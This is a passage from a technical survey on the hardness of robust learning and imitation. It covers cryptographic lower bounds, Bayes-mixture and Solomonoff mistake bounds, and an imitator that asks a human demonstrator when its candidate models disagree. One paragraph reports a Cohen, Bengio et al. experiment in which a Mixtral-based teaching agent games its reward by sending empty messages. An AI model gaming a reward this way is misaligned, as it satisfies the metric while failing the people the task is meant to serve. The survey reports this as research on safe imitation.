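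This kind of impossibility does not apply to digital images. With a fixed number of pixels and finite precision, only finitely many images are possible, so exhaustive search always ends and the only barrier is the time it takes.

### Are the hard tasks too artificial to matter?

Natural photographs are unlikely to have their label in one pixel and an encrypted copy of it in the others. Bubeck and colleagues themselves described hardness for natural distributions as the most important open question for their thesis. An artificial task can disprove a guarantee meant to hold for every task, but it is weak evidence about why image networks fail.

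Achieving robustness takes little computation for at least one standard distribution. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers Gaussian inputs and functions whose output changes only near a limited boundary. A function has boundary profile K if, for every distance r, at most a fraction K·r of inputs lies within r of its boundary. For a half-space, K is at most about 0.8.

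The algorithm finds a classifier whose standard error is within ε of that of the best function with profile K, and the share of inputs within r of the classifier's boundary is also at most a constant times K·r. If K·r is at most of order ε, the running time is about d^(K²/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Learning the same functions without robustness takes essentially as long, and statistical-query algorithms cannot do much better even on that task. The algorithm is still far from practical, since the exponent is on the order of 100 when K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

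The usual method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies each input by whether the polynomial's value exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier can be accurate but fragile. For example, the sign of a product of many coordinates changes whenever one of them crosses zero, and most inputs have some coordinate close to zero. One remedy would be to limit how much the polynomial varies within distance r of a typical input, but finding a polynomial's maximum over a ball is NP-hard.

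Lange and colleagues avoid this calculation by adding a variable a to the polynomial. They require Q(x, a) to rise with a at least as fast as it changes with x. If x moves to a point x′ at most r away, the prediction Q(x′, 0) then stays between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), which are easy to compute. The actual algorithm allows small violations of this requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed this method.

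The theorem doesn't apply to the cryptographic tasks because their inputs are codewords separated by empty space. A robust classifier can label isolated points in any pattern, however complicated. Gaussian inputs leave no such gaps, so a function that rarely changes over short distances has to be fairly simple. Natural images are neither Gaussian nor isolated codewords, and it isn't clear which is the better model. The guarantee also becomes vacuous once r exceeds 1/K, although a typical input has length √d.

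Learning can also be hard when the inputs follow a natural distribution. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) reports strong computational barriers to learning half-spaces on Gaussian inputs when an adversary has corrupted some of the training labels but left the inputs unchanged.

The hidden function can also be much simpler than a pseudorandom function. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proved that no efficient algorithm can learn decision trees with N input bits and at most N leaves on every distribution, if the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard enough. The LWE problem is to distinguish noisy linear equations that share a secret solution from equations with random right-hand sides. The best known algorithm for learning these trees takes time N^(O(log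 N)), which is about 10^30 steps for N = 1,000, ignoring constants.

Adding the label to the input as an extra bit turns this into a barrier to robust learning. An ordinary learner can just read that bit, but if the adversary can overwrite it, a robust learner has to learn the decision tree. The adversary must not be allowed to change the other bits here, because no error-correcting code protects them and flipping a bit that the tree tests can change its answer. The proof also allows any distribution of inputs, so the data may be unnatural even though the functions are natural.

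More data can sometimes remove a computational barrier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 from logic puzzles with n variables. Each useful example shows the puzzle and one bit of an encoded solution. A learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples, because it can solve the puzzle itself. An efficient learner can copy most of the encoded solution if it has on the order of n examples. With only on the order of log n examples, it would have to solve the puzzle, which it can't do in general unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

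This result is about ordinary learning, but it shows that learning can look intractable at one sample size and become easy at a larger one. In the cryptographic tasks, no polynomial number of examples makes learning easy.

### The assumptions in late 2026

The results differ in how much they assume.

| Task | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | None, but the proof covers only statistical-query algorithms |
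| Generator with a trapdoor | Quadratic residuosity |
| Encoded pseudorandom function | One-way functions exist |
| Codewords with random flips | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Small decision tree with an exposed label | LWE takes nearly exponential time |
| Encoded function that is hard to compute | None |
| Statements and proofs | None |

Each cryptographic assumption in the table implies P ≠ NP, so none has been proved. Quadratic residuosity is the most vulnerable because factoring N breaks it, and a large enough quantum computer could factor N.

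LWE has stronger support. Vardi describes it as a central foundation of modern cryptography, and LWE is hard if certain lattice problems are hard enough for quantum computers in the worst case. But the version Vardi uses assumes more than most of cryptography needs, because it rules out algorithms that are only somewhat faster than exponential as well as polynomial ones.

NP-hardness would be a more secure basis for proving that learning is intractable. But as Blanc and colleagues recount, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that certain standard kinds of proof cannot use NP-hardness to show that learning is intractable at every sample size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Blanc and colleagues got around this by limiting the number of examples.

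The existence of one-way functions is the safest of the cryptographic assumptions because it follows from each of the others. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, the task with the trapdoor generator would become easy, but the task with the encoded pseudorandom function could remain hard. If no one-way functions existed, the converse theorem would rule out every task in which an efficient robust classifier exists and a single efficient adversary reduces all efficient learners to guessing.

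## What a Bayes mixture guarantees on adversarial sequences

In the task built on an encoded pseudorandom function F, an adversary who overwrites a single bit forces every efficient learner to guess. But a Bayes mixture over all 2^128 possible keys mispredicts F at most 128 times if it receives the correct value of F after each prediction, however long the sequence is and whoever chooses the inputs. This guarantee differs from low robust error, which is a probability over random inputs.

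### The log-loss bound

The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives zero. The probabilities of separate steps multiply, so the total log loss is −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigned to the whole sequence.

For a mixture, that probability is the sum of its candidates' probabilities for the sequence, each multiplied by the candidate's prior weight. (Updating the weights after every action gives the same result.) No term in the sum is negative, so for every candidate ν with prior weight w,

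mixture's probability of the sequence ≥ w · (ν's probability of the sequence)

and taking logarithms gives

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of ν + log₂(1/w)

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this one-line proof for binary sequences. The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so the adversary may know all the weights and choose each input after seeing every earlier prediction.

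A mixture can give equal weight to the two candidates from the first example, one that turns left 90% of the time and one that turns left half the time. After three left turns in a row, the first candidate's log loss is 0.46 bits and the mixture's is 1.23 bits. The difference is 0.77 bits, and it can't exceed 1 bit whatever turns follow.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose now that every candidate is deterministic, so that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Each update then deletes the candidates that predicted the wrong action. Let the mixture predict the action with the most surviving weight behind it. If that prediction is wrong, the correct action had at most half of the surviving weight, so at least half disappears. After k mistakes, at most 2^(−k) is left. The demonstrator's own weight w never disappears, so

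number of mistakes ≤ log₂(1/w)

For K equally weighted candidates, the limit is log₂ K, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents as a result about majority votes among experts. With 2^128 equally weighted keys, the limit is 128. For the 1,001 cuts on the line, a majority vote makes at most nine mistakes in total, even if an adversary picks every point.

A mixture can also draw its action at random from its own prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong actions add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole sequence. This sum is the expected number of mistakes, so it is at most about 89 when the weight w is 2^(−128).

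Sometimes no candidate matches the demonstrator perfectly. The weighted majority algorithm in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) halves a candidate's weight after each mistake instead of deleting the candidate. Each mistake by the vote removes at least a quarter of the total weight, while a candidate that starts with weight w and errs m times keeps w/2^m, so the vote errs at most 2.41·(m + log₂(1/w)) times. If the best candidate starts with weight 2^(−128) and makes 10 mistakes, the vote makes at most 332.

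When a demonstrator acts partly at random, even a perfect copy would often choose differently, so the *Treatise* measures how far the mixture's probabilities are from the demonstrator's instead of counting mistakes. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all actions. The expected total of these distances is again at most ln(1/w). With a weight of 2^(−128), the mixture could predict 60% where the true probability is 50% on at most about 8,800 steps on average.

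### Two rules that agree on all the training data

The limits on mistakes hold only if the demonstrator is on the list of candidates. Otherwise the mixture may keep making mistakes forever, for instance if the demonstrator runs the mixture and always does the opposite of what it predicts. The log-loss bound still holds in that case, but only because every candidate predicts this demonstrator badly too.

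The mixture must also receive the demonstrator's true answer after each prediction. Even then, the bounds limit only the total error, so the mixture can still make a mistake on any particular input.

Suppose an accountant approves or rejects invoices, and an imitator has two candidate rules for what the accountant does.

- Rule A approves every invoice from a known supplier.
- Rule B does the same unless the supplier's bank account has changed.

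Rule A is simpler and starts with a weight of 0.8, and rule B starts with 0.2. In 10,000 training invoices, no known supplier changes its account. Both rules predict every decision equally well, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

A fraudster then takes a genuine invoice and replaces the account number. If the accountant follows rule B, the correct action is to reject the invoice, but the mixture gives approval a probability of 80%. The mixture's log loss on this invoice is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits. This is all the excess loss that the bound allows for rule B, and the ten thousand earlier correct predictions used none of it.

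What happens next depends on whether the mixture is still learning. The table shows how many of 1,000 such forgeries it approves.

| Imitator | Takes the likelier action | Draws its action at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the accountant's decision each time and updates | 1 | 0.8 on average |
| Frozen after training | 1,000 | 800 on average |

The proof requires the weights to change after a mistake, so the guarantee doesn't cover later inputs to a predictor whose weights are frozen. This includes a network that developers train once and then deploy with fixed weights, unless something else corrects it. The total also doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does, and one approved forgery may be enough to ruin the company.

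More training would help only if it included a changed account number. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that a mixture over programs always has this problem with events it has never encountered. For any program in the mixture, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then does something else. If the change takes 20 extra bits of code, the altered program has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. That ratio stays the same however much data arrives before the event, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. There are also always simple events that have yet to occur, and the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly over time than every computable function that tends to infinity.

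An action with a one-in-a-million chance may not matter if the imitator draws its actions at random, but it can matter if another system searches for such actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher, starting from the predictions of the language model Mixtral and limiting the agent's total departure from them over a conversation. The reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. The agent used most of the permitted departure early on, when it switched to sending empty messages. After a few of these, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent required little further departure. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

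### The Solomonoff mixture and why no computer can run it

The bounds depend on the list only through the demonstrator's weight, so the list can be any length. It can even contain every program, as in the Solomonoff mixture, which gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2^(−L). If a 10-kilobyte program could reproduce a deterministic demonstrator, the mixture would mispredict it at most about 80,000 times.

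The figure depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is a fixed number of bits. But Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, one can choose two languages that make the difference arbitrarily large.

A short argument, which Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows that no program can provide this guarantee for all computable sequences. If a program P could, a second program could run P at each step and output whichever bit P gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so P should make only a limited number of mistakes on it. But P's preferred bit is wrong at every step (or the two bits are tied), so P incurs at least 1 bit of log loss per step forever, which contradicts the guarantee.

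A computer can still approximate the mixture by running all programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print the observed sequence. This estimate of the sequence's probability never falls, and it approaches the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimate of a ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no algorithm can approximate the predictions steadily from below. The estimates eventually settle, but the user can never be sure that they are close to the true values.

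Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method can exist, whereas Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland treat the Solomonoff mixture as the formal optimum. This dispute matters less for comparing imitators, because a computable mixture gives the same kind of guarantee for any demonstrator who answers within a known time limit.

### Mixtures over time-limited programs

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) restricts the list to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. The log-loss bound holds for every demonstrator on this shorter list. A computer can find the mixture's predictions by running every program on the list, which takes time of order 2^l · t. With l = 128 and a microsecond per program, one prediction would take about 10^25 years.

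Putnam's argument does not apply here. A demonstrator that contradicts this mixture must first compute the mixture's prediction. That takes far more than t steps by this method, so the demonstrator is not on the list.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) avoids fixing a time limit in advance by dividing each program's weight by its running time. If an L-bit program produces the demonstrator's whole sequence in T steps, the total log loss is at most L + log₂ T bits. For a 1,000-bit program that runs for a trillion steps, this allows at most 1,039 mistakes, only 39 more than the bound without the time penalty.

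Filan and colleagues' method for computing these predictions takes doubly exponential time in the length of the sequence. An older version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which penalizes long programs more heavily, takes exponential time. Neither can run in polynomial time on every sequence. If one could, a fast program could generate a sequence that contradicts its prediction at every step, which the loss bound rules out.

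Schmidhuber's version runs in polynomial time on any one sequence that a fast program generates, but the running time in the proof contains a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the program's length. For L = 128, this factor alone is about 10^77.

According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), the probabilities of a time-limited universal mixture can be computed efficiently, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions do not exist. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe a polynomial-time method related to Solomonoff's, but it works only if an efficient algorithm can estimate how far time-limited programs can compress a string.

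### An imitator that asks when its candidates disagree

When an imitator acts in the world, its mistakes also change the situations it faces later. If it errs on a fraction ε of the situations a demonstrator normally encounters, the known upper bound on its errors over T steps grows like T²ε, because one mistake can lead to situations the demonstrator never met. According to Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts after each episode. Their 2022 imitator needs no restarts and asks for help with unfamiliar inputs.

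At each step it does the following.

1. It ranks the candidates by current weight. A candidate counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all candidates ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.
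4. It updates the weights only when the demonstrator has acted.

If two leading candidates turn left with probabilities of 90% and 50%, the imitator turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks with probability 40%. In the invoice example, with α = 0.01, both rules are leading candidates. The imitator approves ordinary invoices by itself, so it no longer needs the accountant's decision on every invoice. When an account number has changed, the lowest probability is zero for both approval and rejection, so the imitator is certain to ask. It therefore asks about the first forgery instead of making a mistake.

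Let w be the demonstrator's prior weight and A the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove three main bounds.

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading candidates at every step.
- The cubes of the asking probabilities, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most A·(24/w + 12)/α³.
- If the true policy always stays among the leading candidates, the cubed differences between the imitator's and the demonstrator's action probabilities have an expected total of at most the same amount divided by 1 − α/w.

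Unlike the log-loss bound, the first bound limits what the imitator can do on a single input. While the true policy is among the leading candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, even on the first altered input.

The protection is weaker for actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. A given action can be up to twice as likely as with the demonstrator alone, counting the steps on which the demonstrator is asked to act, and such factors can multiply over a long run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that the probability of a bad event that unfolds over many steps tends to zero under the imitator as it does under the demonstrator, but possibly far more slowly. This result also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

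The number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w, whereas the number of mistakes by a majority vote grows only with log(1/w). Suppose there are 100 equally weighted candidates, of which one always continues and each of the other 99 stops on a different input. A majority vote makes at most one mistake. The cautious imitator, with α at most 0.01, may need 99 queries, because on each of those 99 inputs one leading candidate disagrees with the rest.

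Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also ran the imitator on a small simulated task. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 candidate policies. Clients quit if they find strong statistical evidence that the recommendations don't match the right probabilities.

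Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests per run. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported candidate gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 22%. Other leading candidates gave it between 11% and 44%. The imitator used the lowest value, 11%, which left a higher probability of asking the agent.

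The theoretical limit on how much the imitator asks is far more pessimistic than the result of this run. With the experiment's α = 10^(−14) and equal starting weights for all candidates, the chance that the true policy ever drops out of the leading group is at most about 5 in a billion. But the limit on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is about 2 × 10^50, while the actual sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 even if the imitator always asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α and w a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest that an initial period of watching the demonstrator would often raise w enough to help.

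Like the plain mixture, this imitator requires the demonstrator to be on its list. The designer must also set α well below w, which means estimating the prior weight of an unknown policy. Restricting the candidates to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable, but still impractical. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues called a tractable approximation an open question. They thought a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to rely on it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there was a strong argument that the group covered all the important possibilities.

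## Why efficient imitators cannot match the mixture on every demonstrator

If one-way functions exist, no efficient imitator can match a Bayes mixture's mistake bound for every efficient demonstrator. The proof needs only random inputs and a demonstrator with a secret key, with no adversary to alter the inputs.

### A demonstrator with a secret key

Suppose a demonstrator receives random 128-bit inputs and answers each input x with the bit F(x), where F is a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key. The imitator is given the definition of F but not the key, and it predicts each answer before receiving the correct one. The mixture over all keys makes at most 128 mistakes in total, while any efficient imitator is wrong about half the time, which is about 500,000 mistakes on a million inputs.

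If an efficient imitator averaged 505,000 correct predictions per million, a tester could use it to tell F from a truly random function. The tester has a black box that contains one of the two and repeats three steps a million times.

1. Draw a random input and record the imitator's prediction.
2. Query the box for the correct answer.
3. Give that answer to the imitator.

The tester guesses that the box contains F if the imitator was right more than 502,500 times. Inputs practically never repeat, so if the box contains a truly random function, each new answer is a coin toss independent of the earlier ones. The number of correct predictions then averages 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so it exceeds 502,500 in only about 3 runs in 10 million. If the box contains F, the number can average 505,000 only if it exceeds 502,500 in at least one run in 200. The test therefore distinguishes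 F from a random function and takes little longer than running the imitator, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

Goldberg and colleagues write out the general version, with one fresh input after training. It rules out any advantage over guessing that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in the key length n. The mixture makes at most n mistakes, while an efficient imitator errs on about half of any polynomial number of inputs. (The formal statement lets n grow, because for any single key length, trying every key takes a fixed, if enormous, amount of time.)

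The gap in log loss is just as wide. The mixture's total loss is at most 128 bits, while an efficient imitator's average loss can't be noticeably lower than the 1 bit per input it would get by guessing.

According to *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025), pseudorandom functions stay hard to learn even if the inputs are not random strings, as long as they are drawn uniformly from a set with more than polynomially many members. The learner can remember answers it has seen, but its expected accuracy on other inputs is one half. If there are a trillion possible account numbers and the learner has seen a million examples, at most about one in a million later inputs will be one it has already seen.

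A short, fast program can imitate this demonstrator perfectly, since it only has to contain the key. The data also determine the key. If wrong keys agree with the demonstrator only by chance, the probability that any wrong key fits 160 examples is about one in 4 billion. The only difficulty is finding the key. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves a related result about program search. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of targets, each generated by a short, fast program, and any polynomial-time search fails to find such a program for nearly all of them.

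Broader mixtures have the same advantage, though they may make a small number of additional errors. If the code for F takes 10,000 bits, the Solomonoff mixture mispredicts this demonstrator at most about 10,128 times.

### Extrapolating any efficient process

The keyed demonstrator is one case of a general equivalence. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) describes a task called universal extrapolation, which Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin studied in 1990. A known polynomial-time program M turns random bits into a text, and the task is to take the beginning of the text and sample a continuation with the same probabilities as M. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that this can be done efficiently for every such M if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

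For one direction, a single program M is enough. Let f be a one-way function, and let M pick a random z and write f(z) followed by z. Anyone who can continue the text after f(z) as M would has found an input that f maps to f(z), and so has inverted f.

For the other direction, suppose that every efficiently computable function can be inverted. This includes the function that maps M's random bits to the beginning of its text. An extrapolator can therefore find random bits that would have produced the observed beginning, run M on them, and read off what comes next. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, call this step reverse sampling. It has to choose evenly among all the random bits that fit. Otherwise the extrapolator might always find bits that lead to the same continuation, even when M's continuations would vary. Goldberg and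 colleagues cite a theorem of Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showing that if all candidate one-way functions can be inverted, they can also be inverted in a way that chooses nearly evenly among the solutions.

The extrapolator has M's full program and lacks only M's random bits, such as a key. So publishing a demonstrator's source code would not be enough to make the demonstrator easy to imitate.

M can also be a time-limited Bayes mixture, which picks a program at random according to the prior weights and runs it for a limited time. Extrapolating M then means predicting as the mixture does. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could therefore approximate the mixture well on average over programs drawn from the prior. But this average guarantees little about any particular demonstrator, because a given 1,000-bit program is drawn with a probability of only about 2^(−1000).

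Liu and Pass also connect one-way functions to compression, measured by the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. One-way functions exist if and only if this length is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets it wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the strings of n bits. A trivial way to estimate the length is to assume the string can't be compressed. For strings of 1,000 bits, this estimate is too high by more than 10 bits for at most about one string in a thousand. If an efficient algorithm succeeded slightly more often than such trivial estimates, it could break one-way functions.

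### Five learning tasks that cryptography rules out

Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks from the most to the least demanding. In all of them, the data come from efficient sources.

- Extrapolation: see the first part of a sequence from an unknown program, and sample the next block with nearly the right probabilities.
- Distribution learning: see independent samples from an unknown source, and build a program that generates new ones with nearly the same probabilities.
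- Agnostic learning: predict labels almost as well as the best circuit of a given size.
- PAC learning with label queries: predict the labels that an unknown circuit of a given size assigns, with permission to ask for the labels of chosen inputs.
- Heuristic learning: do slightly better than guessing, on average over randomly chosen circuits and inputs.

An efficient algorithm for one task yields efficient algorithms for all the less demanding ones. For example, an algorithm that extrapolates sequences can also be used to learn a distribution. Independent samples from the distribution form a sequence whose next block always follows the same distribution, so an extrapolator with some samples stored as its past is a generator for that distribution.

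Even heuristic learning fails on the keyed demonstrator, because the demonstrator's key and inputs are both random. So if one-way functions exist, none of the five tasks has an efficient algorithm.

A language model generates text, and generating can be easier than answering. For example, writing down two large primes with their product is easy, but factoring a given product is not. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* proves that this difference can arise in learning. It uses a one-way permutation (a one-way function that gives a different output for every input) to build a class of functions for which an efficient learner can generate correct pairs of inputs and answers, but no efficient learner can learn to answer the inputs it is given.

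The advantage disappears for a generator that must work for every efficient source. Goldberg and colleagues show this by training such a generator on pairs of random inputs x and answers F(x), where F is a pseudorandom function. They then check the answer in a newly generated pair, rejecting the pair if its input was in the training data. The generator would usually pass this test, but with a truly random function it could only guess. It would therefore break every pseudorandom function, so one-way functions could not exist either. Without one-way functions, a learner can run the generator backwards from any given input to recover suitable random bits, then read off the answer. Efficient generation for all sources thus implies efficient answering for all of them.

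The survey's polynomial-time version of Solomonoff's method can extrapolate every efficient source, assuming that the compressed length of a string can be estimated efficiently. Specifically, given any string and any time limit t, an efficient algorithm must return a number that is, up to a logarithmic term, at least the length of the shortest program that prints the string and at most the length of the shortest program that prints it in time t.

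The method predicts from a time-limited mixture. The known way to sample from this mixture takes time exponential in the history's computational depth, which is roughly the history's code length under the mixture minus the length of its shortest program. A source with an s-bit program can produce a history with depth on the order of s, which would make the method far too slow. The method therefore divides the history into blocks. The candidate programs can read all the earlier blocks, and the method conditions only on the part of the current block seen so far. The depths of the blocks add up to at most about s plus a logarithmic amount per block. With enough blocks, most have only logarithmic depth, and sampling from those takes polynomial time.

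The polynomial-time version of Solomonoff's method has a much larger data bound than the original. Suppose each block of the original sequence is a single bit, the source has a 1,000-bit program, and the predicted probabilities should be within 0.1 of the true ones on 90% of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Solomonoff's original method needs a sequence of about a million bits, while the bound for the polynomial-time version is about 10^14 bits. The assumption about compression is also very strong, since it implies that one-way functions do not exist.

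### A demonstrator who is hard to imitate only on chosen inputs

The keyed demonstrator is hard to imitate even on random inputs. Some other demonstrators are easy to imitate on random inputs from any distribution and become hard only when an adversary chooses the inputs.

If a class over n-bit inputs can be learned from polynomially many random examples, a learner with unlimited computing time can also limit itself to polynomially many mistakes against an adversary. It does this by taking a majority vote of the candidates consistent with every example so far. Blum proved in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* (1990) that this no longer holds for efficient learners if one-way functions exist.

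Blum's construction uses a generator that turns a secret seed of k bits into 2k bits that look random. The left and right halves of the output are new seeds, which the generator can expand again. After k rounds, the seeds form a binary tree with the secret seed at the root and 2^k leaves, numbered from left to right. Each leaf's label is its last bit.

The demonstrator's input for leaf i contains the leaf's number and some values from inside the tree. Wherever the path from the root to leaf i turns left, the input includes the value of the right child at that turn. With k = 4, there are 16 leaves, and the input for leaf 5 contains two such values.

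| Turn on the path to leaf 5 | Value included in the input | Leaves below that value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right child of the root | 8 to 15 |
| Right | None | |
| Left | Right-hand neighbour on the third level | 6 and 7 |
| Right | None | |

Anyone who has this input can apply the generator to these values and compute leaves 6 to 15, with their labels and their complete inputs. But the values reveal nothing useful about leaf 5 itself or about leaves 0 to 4, because that would require running the generator backwards. In general, an input gives away everything to its right, and any leaf there takes at most on the order of k² applications of the generator to reach, even if it is exponentially far away. (Strings that are not genuine inputs all have label 0.)

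Learning from random examples is easy. The learner keeps the lowest-numbered example with label 1, uses it to compute the answers for all higher numbers, and answers 0 for lower ones. It can go wrong only on inputs with label 1 that are below the example it kept. On any distribution, 300 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. According to *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (2020), an efficient learner can do this while protecting the privacy of every training example.

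Suppose an adversary presents the inputs from right to left, starting with the last leaf. The learner could have computed everything it has seen so far from the current input, so past examples don't help it, and it errs on about half of the inputs. Asking for labels doesn't help either, because the learner cannot write down a genuine input further to the left. With k = 128, it would make about 500,000 mistakes on a million inputs, whereas the mixture over all seeds makes at most 128.

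Suppose a developer trains an imitator for the same class on 300 random examples, confirms on further random inputs that its error is below 1%, and then freezes it. Someone who knows the seed can then write genuine inputs that lie to the left of every training example. No efficient learner with the same training data can predict the labels of those inputs better than chance. An ideal mixture, frozen or not, would make practically no mistakes on them, because a single example with label 1 almost always contains enough information to determine the seed.

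An imitator that only generates typical behaviour may avoid the problem. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) modifies Blum's class so that predicting against an adversary remains hard, but an efficient learner can produce nearly uniform random examples with label 1. In the original class, strings with label 1 can be so rare that learning the labels and then drawing random strings until one has label 1 takes exponential time.

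Blum's class is hard because of the order of the inputs. *Learning with Simulators* shows that learning can be about as easy as from independent examples if the inputs come from a non-adversarial process that the learner can simulate.

### Fast training is not enough

In practice, developers have good methods for fitting a model to a fixed set of data. These methods might help them build an imitator that keeps up with an adversary. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied how much an ideal fitting method would help.

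In their setting, a player chooses one of N candidates in each round, and then learns how well each would have done. The goal is an average loss close to that of the best candidate. The player may call a procedure that instantly finds the best candidate for any collection of past rounds. The total time needed to bring the average excess loss below a small constant, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is then

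- on the order of log N when the rounds are independent random draws
- on the order of √N when an adversary picks them
- on the order of N when an adversary picks them and the player has no such procedure.

With N = 2^128 candidates and a billion steps per second, the √N steps take about 585 years. This theorem needs no unproved assumption, unlike Blum's, but it relies on the learner's limited access to the candidates, as does Montasser's lower bound on calls to RERM. A learner that can exploit the candidates' structure may be much faster, and Hazan and Koren mention linear and convex problems where time polynomial in log N is enough.

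Developers often respond to a failure by retraining on all the data, including the failure, and deploying the new model. Consider again 100 candidates, of which one always continues and each of the others stops on a different input. Retraining may return any candidate that fits the data so far. If it returns one that stops on a new input each time, an adversary can present that input after each retraining and cause 99 mistakes in all, whereas a majority vote of the candidates makes at most one.

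Foster, Han and colleagues (2024) proved in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* that this weakness is general. No method that uses only the latest fitted model can guarantee low total error against an adversary. A method that combines all the models fitted so far can come close to the best possible error, but under standard complexity assumptions no efficient algorithm can do this in general. However, when the learner predicts probabilities of outcomes, as a language model does, and is scored by squared Hellinger distance, working only from fitted models is no harder computationally than working directly from the data.

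### From robust classifiers to imitators

Tasks in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to find lead to the same conclusion about imitators only in some cases. Whether the inference holds depends on what counts as the right answer on an altered input, whether anyone corrects the imitator, and which demonstrators it must be able to copy.

In the task with an exposed label, the first bit of each input is the label and the rest encodes it with a pseudorandom function. The adversary overwrites the first bit, and a robust classifier must still give the original label. An imitator must instead match the demonstrator. One demonstrator might read the first bit and another might decode the rest with the key, but the training data look the same in both cases.

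Suppose the mixture's list contains the first-bit rule and a decoding rule for every key, with the most weight on the first-bit rule because it is simplest. Training eliminates nearly all the wrong keys. The imitators then behave as follows on inputs with an overwritten first bit.

| Demonstrator | Efficient imitator | Frozen mixture | Mixture with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first bit | No mistakes | No mistakes | No mistakes |
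| Decodes with the key | Wrong about half the time | Wrong about half the time | One mistake |

There is no barrier if the demonstrator reads the first bit, although the imitator's fixed-label error is 100%. If the demonstrator decodes, the efficient imitator fails, but so does a frozen mixture, because the data also fit the simpler first-bit rule. The mixture outperforms the efficient imitator only when both receive corrections. The mixture then drops the first-bit rule after that rule's first mistake and is always right from then on, while the efficient imitator cannot compute the correct answers and keeps guessing.

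The keyed demonstrator and Blum's class show that an efficient imitator can do worse than the mixture, with or without corrections. In both, the training data determine the demonstrator's answers on every input that matters, so the imitator's only obstacle is computing them. A barrier to robust classification does not by itself show that an efficient imitator does worse.

The choice of demonstrators matters even more, because all these proofs show that no efficient imitator succeeds with every efficient demonstrator. Goldberg and colleagues similarly argue that the success of machine learning does not contradict the theory, because practical algorithms are not known to have guarantees for all circuits or to break cryptography. They expect that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

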